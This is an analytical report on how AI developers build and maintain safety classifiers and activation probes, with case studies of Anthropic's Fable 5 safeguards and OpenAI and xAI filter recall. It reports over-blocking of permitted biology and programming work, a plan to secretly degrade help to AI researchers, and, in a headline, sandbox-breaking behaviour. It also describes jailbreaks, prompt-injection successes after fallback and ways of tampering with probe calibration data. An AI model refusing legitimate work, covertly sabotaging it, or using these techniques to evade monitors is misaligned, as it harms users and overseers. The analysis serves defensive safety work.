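Three of the six threats were disguises, such as writing a request in classical Chinese. Someone can disguise almost any request this way, so Sangfor generated examples across ten categories of harm and retrained its classifier once. With a bank of detectors, it would probably have had to retrain every one. But a bank needs only one new detector for a new harm such as gambling. Which design takes less upkeep therefore depends partly on whether new disguises or new harms appear more often.

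### Narrowing a rule

Suppose a developer decides that its cyber filter should stop blocking discussion of published software flaws. If it uses a bank of separate detectors, it can retrain the cyber detector and leave the others unchanged. It still has to check for gaps between the detectors, because the narrower rule may exclude some harmful content that no other detector covers.

When rules change, as they did when Anthropic rewrote its rules for biology, the developer of a policy-conditioned classifier may be able to edit the policy text instead of retraining. But editing the text doesn't always change the verdict, as Li and colleagues found with DynaGuard, and dedicated classifiers can be more accurate.

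Training on one set of rules may be part of the cause. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with harmful images and edited copies that differ only in the harmful detail, such as a weapon turned into a camera. People labelled 62 pairs under five policies, from L1, which allows every image, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model for images and text, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The scores are F1, except for L1, which uses accuracy because no image counts as harmful.

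| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 20.6% | 37.4% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on L4 | 62.7% | 14.6% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 58.4% |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7% | 19.2% | 41.0% | 73.0% | 84.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0% | 20.6% | 35.0% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on L4 | 43.2% | 19.2% | 38.6% | 75.2% | 73.6% |
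| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4% | 18.4% | 37.8% | 71.6% | 72.9% |

After fine-tuning on L1, the model called everything safe. This is the most dramatic result, but it is not very informative because L1 contains only "safe" labels. Fine-tuning on L4, which reflects ordinary social norms, is a more realistic case, and it raised the score on L4 by 3 points and lowered the score on L5 by 12. Fine-tuning on L5 did less damage than Piao and colleagues suggest. It lowered the score on L1 by 7 points and on L2 by 1, while the scores on L3 and L4 rose slightly. With so few images, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

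Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts instead of training it to imitate example answers, mostly avoided the damage. But the model learned less, scoring 72.9% on L5 compared with 84.4% after fine-tuning.

The researchers found a larger loss in QwenGuard-7B, an existing image classifier. It scored 84.6% on the benchmark that matches its training but averaged only 32.8% over the five policies, compared with 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they asked it to count the incoming cars in a photo, it returned a safety assessment. A developer who fine-tunes a policy-conditioned classifier heavily on today's rules may therefore find it harder to change those rules by editing the policy text.

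Developers can also learn from a classifier's mistakes in use without changing its weights. *LiSA* (2026) proposes turning occasional user reports into reusable guidance for a fixed classifier, because repeated retraining is often impractical when failures are rare.

### Replacing the main model

Probes read the main model's activations, so they depend on that model in a way that text classifiers don't. The same activation may carry different information in a new model, so the probe's learned weights may no longer fit. If the new model has a different number of activations, the old probe can't run.

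Even small updates can make a probe unreliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models and retested the unchanged probes. It measured each probe's AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, did so in 43%.

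The damage also varied by subject. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for probes that detect harmful requests. A developer with several probes therefore can't check one and assume the others still work.

In a smaller check, retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the updated models still contained the information, but in a different form. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels, which runs the same prompts through the old and new versions of the model and learns to translate the new activations into the old ones. It recovered at least half of the lost performance in all 111 cases that needed repair, which is a lenient standard for success. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes activations relative to a set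 of reference examples, to make probes portable from the start.

A probe can keep a high AUC after a model update and still need a new threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left them unchanged through 16 updates of public models. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test.

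This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If harmless scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at threshold T is

1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the order stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 15%.

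To restore the false-positive rate, the developer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and move the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. This brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This step was still needed after the activations were translated, because the rate often stayed far from its target.

The stored prompts need protection from tampering. Shire and Kim tested a set of 1,000 prompts that included ten harmful ones, chosen because the probe scored them highest. With the threshold set from these prompts, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The 1% limit allows ten of the 1,000 prompts to score above the threshold, and the ten harmful ones used up that allowance.

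A bank of ten probes needs ten new thresholds, but the developer can set them all with one set of ordinary harmless prompts. Those prompts can't show whether each probe still catches its own category of harm. In another experiment by Shire and Kim, an attacker who controlled the update reduced detection of one of three targeted harm categories in three of five attempts. Neither the AUC check nor an estimate of the false-positive rate revealed the drop, but a check with labelled harmful prompts from all three categories did. The developer therefore has to keep harmful test examples for every category and rerun them after each update.

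## Anthropic's cyber and biology classifiers in use

Anthropic changed the safeguards on its Claude Fable models at least five times between June and November 2026, and most of the changes concerned a single category of harm. The public record is therefore a useful test of the argument that separate detectors are easier to maintain. It has much more detail on how often the filters fire than on how much harm they catch.

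### The launch in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend important software. At the launch, Anthropic argued that the model could make cyberattacks much easier and cheaper. It also said that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons might no longer be enough.

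Fable 5 therefore came with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. When one of them flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the new classifiers work alongside an older set that blocks help with chemical and biological weapons. In biology, the new classifiers are broader and cover most of the subject.

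The cyber classifiers were meant to let ordinary programming requests through, while the biology classifiers sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, harmless or not. Anthropic described this as a temporary compromise made to release the model early. It explained its caution with a test in which its models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The models did better than specialized protein models, although nobody had trained them for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

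In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. This average doesn't show which users had the fallbacks. For example, if 3% of sessions were about biology and all of them had a fallback, more than 95% of all sessions could still have had none.

The cyber classifiers did well in launch tests. When Anthropic set Fable 5 to refuse flagged requests instead of passing them on, the model made no progress on a set of cyber tasks. An outside partner sent it harmful single-message requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results are good evidence that the classifiers catch open requests for help with attacks, but weaker evidence that they stop patient attackers.

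### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Anthropic restricted a fourth subject, the development of frontier AI models. It worried that Fable 5 would help other companies build equally risky systems without matching safeguards, so the restrictions covered work such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models.

At first these safeguards worked in secret. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the system card's original wording, under which the safeguards would make Fable 5's help less effective, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. Fable 5 would not tell the user or switch to another model. After an outcry, Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours.

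*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's apology and its reasons. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It had chosen invisible safeguards because it could aim them more narrowly and ship them quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called that the wrong tradeoff, and flagged requests began to fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

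If Anthropic is right about probing, its other filters are broad partly because users are told when they trigger one. A worse problem with the secret version was that nobody outside the company could have checked the claim of very few false positives, since a user who gets a poor answer can't tell a false alarm from an ordinary mistake.

### The safety margin and the four bands of cyber rules

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and the reasoning is the same as for the cost-weighted rule. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

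Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a second benefit of a wide margin. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour or get an attacker only slightly past the boundary, so the attacker often reaches content that is probably harmless and still some distance from the dangerous material.

In July, Anthropic published the intended behaviour of the cyber classifiers in four bands.

| Band | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
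|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
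| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, reverse engineering malware | Allow, with occasional blocks by mistake |

(Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.) The safety margin covers much of the low-risk band and some of the benign one. A block on a low-risk request is therefore often intended, even though the sender will see it as a false alarm.

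Some of the distinctions between prohibited and permitted requests are hard for any classifier to apply. The rules prohibit debugging malware but allow people to take it apart to see how it works. If an analyst asks why a captured virus keeps crashing, the request could count as either.

The line is even harder to draw in vulnerability finding, because it depends on what other models can do. When someone asks Fable 5 to check a file for security flaws, it may find a trivial bug or one that only a few experts would have found, and nobody can tell which in advance. A classifier that also reads the answer has more information, but it would still need some idea of what every competing model could have found, and the right verdict changes as those models improve. Training a separate cyber detector doesn't remove this difficulty, because the rule itself creates it.

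### The bypass and the suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It classed the bypass as minor and said it reached only into the safety margin.

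This description fits the vulnerabilities better than the demonstration. Finding flaws that other models can find is in the low-risk band, but developing exploits is in the high-risk band, which Fable 5 was supposed to block. Still, if Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, the bypass gave an attacker very little.

Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that would formalize this argument. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If the first score is zero, the finding counts as informational only. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could find it. The jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner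 detects the flaw.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported, and restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The 99% figure covers one known technique. A classifier trained against a particular attack should be good at recognizing it, so the figure is little evidence of how well the classifier would catch a new one. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how much more often when it announced the change.

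Dividing the safeguards by category helped in this case, as supporters of that approach would hope. Anthropic was able to repair the cyber safeguards in less than three weeks without announcing any change to the biology ones. The division also kept the extra false alarms within one subject. But cybersecurity is closely related to programming, one of the model's main uses, so the false alarms affected programmers who had never asked for help with an attack.

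### Rewriting the biology rules

Until August 7, the biology safeguards stayed almost as broad as they had been at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company replaced them. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training data from the constitution and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

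Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, help students and support doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic's examples show why legitimate requests are hard to separate from dangerous ones. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom.

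Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. If the mix of questions stayed the same, an 85% fall in blocks means that the new classifier still blocks roughly 15% of biology queries and allows at least 85 of every 100 that the launch version blocked. If the company is right that those newly allowed requests are safe to answer, the launch version's precision (the share of its blocks that were justified) was at most 15%.

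It is unclear which requests the 85% covers. In August, Anthropic applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if such requests made up nearly all the fallbacks. If they didn't, the total fell by less than 85%, and the estimate that 15% of biology queries still fall back is too low.

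The evidence on dangerous requests is vaguer. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on dual-use research. "Generally" could mean 99% of such requests or 85%, and that difference matters a great deal for biological weapons.

The rewrite took about two months from launch. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model by weeks or months, so the broad classifier let everyone else use it in the meantime. This is an advantage of treating biology separately, because a company with one threshold for all harms would have had to either release the model with weak protection in biology or block far more requests in every other subject.

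### Fewer blocks in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with new cyber safeguards. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to have about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the drop comes from the rules, which now allow Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Penetration testing, exploit generation and scanning compiled programs still trigger a fallback. The comparison is also with the July classifier, which had made false alarms more common, so some of the improvement may only have undone that increase.

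Anthropic announced the next version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Early testing showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Date | Change | Reported effect | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | Blocks over 99% of attempts with Amazon's technique, with more false alarms in routine coding | Fable 5 at launch |
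| August 7 | New biology rules and classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| September 1 | New cyber safeguards in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks (cyber 60%, biology 40%) | Fable 5.1 |

The November figures make it possible to estimate how the blocks divided between the two subjects. Suppose cyber and biology accounted for all of them, and let c be the share that came from cyber before the update. Then

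60c + 40(1 − c) = 55,

which gives c = 0.75. So about three quarters of the blocks in Fable 5.1 came from the cyber safeguards. Of every 100 earlier blocks, 75 were for cyber and 25 for biology, and after the update 30 and 15 would remain. Cyber's share would then be two thirds.

The estimate depends on how Anthropic rounded its percentages. If it rounded to the nearest whole number, cyber's earlier share of the blocks was between 70% and 80%. If it rounded to the nearest five, that share could have been anywhere from half to all. Any blocks from Fable's safeguards for distillation and AI development would also change the result. Even so, cyber was probably the larger source of interruptions in these products, which include a programming tool.

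The September and November reductions can't be multiplied to get a total for cyber, because the first covers sessions in Claude Code and the second covers blocks in three products. Two successive drops of 60% would leave 16% of the original interventions only if both measured the same thing. Neither figure gives the number of blocks, so it's unclear whether a typical programmer is still blocked every week or every few months.

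In Fable 5.2, flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. The fallback model has to be weak in the flagged subject but good at everything else. Anthropic considers Opus 5 limited enough in biology to fill this role. For cyber it has kept the older Opus 4.8, probably because Opus 5 is skilled enough at hacking to need cyber classifiers of its own.

### When the weaker model answers

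Some of Anthropic's tests suggest that fallback can make the whole system less safe. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis of the Fable 5.1 release, collects results from tests that Anthropic ran with its production safeguards on.

Several of these tests involved prompt injection. In one coding test, Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A stronger attacker had some successes against the fallback model, but none in Fable 5.1's own 2,826 answers. In a test where the models operated a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks happened after a fallback.

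The comparison is not entirely fair to the fallback models, because the classifiers send them the requests that look most like attacks. Fable 5.1 might have done worse on those than on the requests it handled itself. But Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in its alignment tests, where Fable 5.1 with fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

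The problem may come partly from treating malicious users and prompt injections as one category of danger. The cyber classifiers exist mainly to keep a powerful model's skills away from malicious users, so switching to a less skilled model makes sense for that purpose. In a prompt injection, the user is usually innocent and needs a model that will recognize the hidden instruction. If the classifier is triggered because the instruction looks like hacking, the user gets a model that is easier to fool. A developer could solve this by refusing in such cases or by choosing a fallback model that resists injection better, but the system would first have to distinguish the two situations, whether it uses one classifier or many.

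Fallback also makes the model worse at unrelated work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to interventions by an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards. paddo points out that the 66 tasks involve subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics chip performance, none of them obviously about cybersecurity. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain some of the gap. Still, people who work in those fields would notice a loss of even about three tasks in 66.

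According to the same analysis, the testing company Trajectory Labs sent 6,500 requests over 74 hours but failed to make Fable 5.1 write a working exploit by itself. It obtained four exploits, but each one required help from a second, weaker model.

### Lifting one domain's safeguards

Through a verification programme, Anthropic can relax the safeguards on one subject for people who show that they need this. From the start, the company planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards in place. For its software-defence partners, it lifted the cyber safeguards instead.

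The Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved researchers access to Mythos models with safeguards suited to professional research and development in biology. All other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and, at the launch of Mythos 5.1, offered access only to US organizations.

Anthropic's system for cybersecurity is more elaborate. The *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on October 6, has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response, malware analysis and checking reported vulnerabilities, and both individuals and organizations can apply for it. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development, with up to 75 users per organization. Specialized Access is for authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews every application for this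 tier together with the US government. All tiers forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent.

Through these programmes, Anthropic learns who is making a request and what authorization they have, which the text of the request often doesn't show. Checking an applicant's identity, employer and security practices is slow but far more reliable than guessing from the wording. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made the wait for Red Team Access longer.

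The tiers also leave out some legitimate users. Only organizations can apply for the tier that covers exploit development, so an independent bug hunter can't get access to it. Even for approved users, a classifier may block work that their tier allows. The main model may also refuse such work, because relaxing a classifier doesn't change what the model learned to refuse in training.

Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan can also get some of the cyber programme's benefits without joining it. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses a Mythos model to scan their code and reports what it finds. Customers can't give the model their own instructions, so Anthropic controls what they can ask instead of checking who they are.

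### What users complained about

Programmers and security workers complained that the safeguards interrupted legitimate work. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

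In early September, a commenter on the forum Hacker News who claimed to be in the cyber programme said Fable was still unusable for detection engineering, which means writing rules that spot attackers on a network. The October version of the programme lists detection engineering under its lowest tier and gives members access to Mythos models, so Anthropic has addressed the complaint, at least in the programme's terms.

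Over-blocking in biology became a running joke. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer saying that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped partway through a task. Anthropic replied that it had known the launch settings would frustrate biologists but had accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

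These complaints are anecdotes, and the reports don't name a working biologist who lost time to the filter. The complaints are easy to believe because they match Anthropic's own admissions, but they don't show how often the filter misses real harm. Users often report needless blocks, while someone who gets dangerous help has every reason to keep quiet. A company that adjusts its filters mainly in response to feedback will therefore hear much more about false alarms than about missed harm.

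### Separate categories or broad rules?

Most of the frustration with Fable 5 came from how much Anthropic chose to block. A single classifier with the same biology rules would have stopped the same questions about symptoms and school biology. Much of the later improvement came from narrower rules, such as the permission to look for vulnerabilities, and from better training data. A developer with a single classifier for all harms could have made both changes.

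Dividing the safeguards into categories let Anthropic change them for one subject at a time. It could keep biology almost closed while leaving other subjects open, repair the cyber safeguards in June and rewrite the biology rules in August. It could also send requests on each subject to a different fallback and lift one set of safeguards for verified users.

However, a single model with category scores could do nearly all of this. Anthropic describes retraining its biology classifier separately, which suggests separate models, but it's unclear from the announcements whether the classifiers share any weights. If they do, the record is better evidence about separate rules and thresholds than about separate detectors. Anthropic also didn't run a single classifier alongside its own system for comparison.

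It is also unclear how much protection each relaxation removed. In the invented example below, a biology filter receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and blocks 10,000 requests. Both updates would let the developer announce 85% fewer blocks.

| Version | Requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10,000 | 98 | 2 |
| After retraining a better classifier | 1,500 | 97 | 3 |
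| After only raising the threshold | 1,500 | 75 | 25 |

Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and says it became better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, so the second row is probably closer to the truth than the third. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. An outsider would need to know the recall of the old and new versions on the same harmful requests, separately for cyber and biology, to check these claims. The announcements of the August and September changes give the drop in interventions but not this comparison.

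Anthropic may have good reasons to keep some of this private, since detailed results could show attackers where a classifier is weak. One recall figure per subject would reveal much less. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has already had access to two versions of the cyber safeguards, could also measure recall without publishing the test requests.

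## Other deployed filters, from biology to self-harm

OpenAI and xAI, which makes the Grok models, have published some recall figures of the kind that Anthropic's announcements about Fable leave out. Most of them are for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Developers say much less about how often their filters miss signs of self-harm, where a good filter has to get help to the user as well as prevent misuse.

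### OpenAI's two stages

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it explained that it uses a cascade for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out everything on the subject, harmful or not. An internal model called Safety Reasoner then compares this content with a detailed taxonomy to determine how the system should respond. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all the compute. OpenAI often starts a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns which risks occur in practice.

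This system is partly a bank of detectors and partly a single classifier. The first stage sorts content by subject, and the second appears to use one kind of model with a different taxonomy for each subject.

For two of its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the main model's activations. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the answer, then blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model.

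### How two recalls multiply

OpenAI tested both stages of its biology filter for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks for users, and then used the same filter for GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card gives the test results.

| Stage | What it has to find | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning model | Weapons content and risky dual-use help among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

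The second stage can only catch what the first one passes on, so

combined recall = recall of the first stage × recall of the second stage on what it receives.

With these figures, the two stages together would catch 0.96 × 0.838, or about 80%, of harmful exchanges. The filter would miss about one in five, more than either stage misses alone.

The multiplication is valid only if the 83.8% was measured on the content that the topic classifier passes on. If it was measured on all harmful content, combined recall could be anywhere from 79.8% to 83.8%. It would be 83.8% if the reasoning model would also have missed everything the topic classifier missed.

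The filter's real recall may differ from 80% for two more reasons. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on cases chosen to be hard, including jailbreaks that had worked on an earlier version, so it probably does better on ordinary harmful requests. The 96% covers biology conversations in general, and a request for help with a pathogen may be easier to recognize as biology than a vague question about a kitchen experiment, or harder if the user has disguised it.

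OpenAI chose high recall over precision and acknowledges that the filter will sometimes block safe uses. In the hard test, about a third of the reasoning model's flags were wrong. That share could be quite different on live traffic. Harmful requests are much rarer there, which would raise it, but most harmless requests are also easier to judge, which would lower it.

### Recall of the whole system

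For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured the two stages together, which avoids the problem of multiplying their separate results. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the test examples, which were a mix of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigators and synthetic cases. The last column below shows calculated recall, assuming the checks on requests and answers miss cases independently.

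| Subject | Recall on requests | Recall on answers | Overall recall | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 71.6% | 81.0% | 81.6% | 94.6% |

Overall recall is higher than either of the other figures, so a case presumably counts as caught if either check flags it. If so, checking requests adds about five points in biology but only 0.6 in cybersecurity. Most of the cyber requests that get through seem to have answers that also get through. This would make sense if, in many of the missed cases, both the request and the answer look like ordinary programming.

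The filter misses 18.4% of the cyber cases, more than three times the share it misses in biology. A single miss rate for both subjects would not show this difference.

OpenAI worries less about a single missed answer than about a method that works repeatedly, because it expects that an attacker would need help with many steps. This argument is stronger for a filter whose misses are random. Suppose an attacker needs k useful answers and keeps trying, and the filter catches each attempt independently with probability r. On average, the attacker will trigger

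k × r / (1 − r)

flags along the way. For ten answers, that is about 182 flags at the biology recall and 44 at the cyber recall. OpenAI reviews accounts that pass certain risk thresholds and can suspend them, so it would have many chances to stop this person.

However, the misses are not random when an attacker uses a universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

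OpenAI later ran its own automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak let the model solve 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks, almost the same as without a jailbreak. OpenAI's filters cut this to 10.0%, and further changes cut it to zero. The drop to 10% is good evidence that the filters add protection, but the drop to zero is weaker evidence because OpenAI made the further changes after seeing this attack.

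### An outside test of biology safeguards

SecureBio, which works to prevent biological threats, tested whether OpenAI's models refuse harmful biology requests and allow harmless ones. OpenAI reports the results for the model and its safeguards together.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

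Out of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the newer model would refuse about 17 more of the harmful ones and about 4 more of the harmless ones than the older model. This is probably a good tradeoff for biological weapons, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so many more people will notice the added refusals of harmless requests.

The 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol is surprising next to the 94.8% recall that OpenAI measured for that model's monitor. Both figures can be right, because SecureBio decided which requests the model should refuse, while OpenAI's test followed its own taxonomy. A developer's recall figure therefore depends heavily on which requests that developer counts as harmful. SecureBio also pointed out that answers to the requests the model didn't refuse can vary a lot in how risky they are.

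### Filters at xAI and Google

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives rare figures for an input filter tested separately from the main model. xAI used single messages that asked for restricted knowledge, then repeated the test with prompt-injection attacks added.

| Subject | Missed in direct requests | Missed with prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3% | 20% |
| Chemistry | 0% | 12% |

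Fairly simple tests can therefore make a filter look much stronger than it is against someone trying to get past it. xAI's filter also covers self-harm and child sexual abuse material, but the company gave no miss rates for these. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) repeats that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests about restricted biology and chemistry, without giving miss rates.

More recent model cards report refusal rates for the whole system. With all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology requests and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry requests, according to xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026). Both figures rise to 100% in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. These figures can't show whether the filter improved, because the main model may have refused requests that the filter missed.

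An outside test of Grok 4.6 was much harder. LatchBio, a biology software company, mixed routine biology tasks with 46 tasks that looked like ordinary research but had a hazard hidden in the data or behind a misleading file name. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model scored above 50% on both measures.

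LatchBio found that nearly all of these refusals came from Grok itself rather than from blocks by the surrounding system. Grok could inspect the files and notice that they didn't match the stated purpose. Even a specialized input filter is unlikely to catch this if it reads only the request. In the other models LatchBio analysed, refusals came overwhelmingly from moderation other than the model itself.

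xAI also rejects Anthropic's approach to flagged requests. It says that it never silently reduces a model's intelligence or falls back to another model. This spares users the lost performance that Fable users complained about, but leaves xAI without that milder alternative to a refusal.

Google DeepMind has disclosed more about its cyber probes than about its other filters. Kramár and colleagues published miss rates, including rates for attacks hidden in long texts, but these are research results, so they don't show how often the probes that now protect Gemini miss an attack.

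### Why self-harm needs a different response

Blocking a request for a nerve agent recipe achieves most of the filter's purpose. If the filter blocks a message from someone who says they want to die, however, that person doesn't get the humane reply they may need, one that points them to help. The system should still refuse to describe methods of suicide, but it should also keep the conversation open, give a crisis line and encourage the person to contact someone they trust.

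Developers have built responses to self-harm into their models as well as their filters. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company works with ThroughLine, a specialist in online crisis support, to learn how a model should respond in different situations. Anthropic uses this advice in training so that Claude doesn't simply refuse to talk about self-harm or misread what the user means.

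Anthropic can also change an answer without blocking it, through what it calls response steering. When one of its classifiers detects a possible violation, the system can add instructions for the main model. Anthropic gives spam and malware as examples. The same approach would suit self-harm, since the system could instruct the model to avoid discussing methods and to mention a local crisis line.

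A developer could instead send a conversation about self-harm to another model, but that model should be better at handling such conversations. By contrast, Anthropic's fallback for cyber requests deliberately sends them to a less capable model. A system that used one fallback for all harms could therefore send a suicidal user to a model that is worse at recognizing distress.

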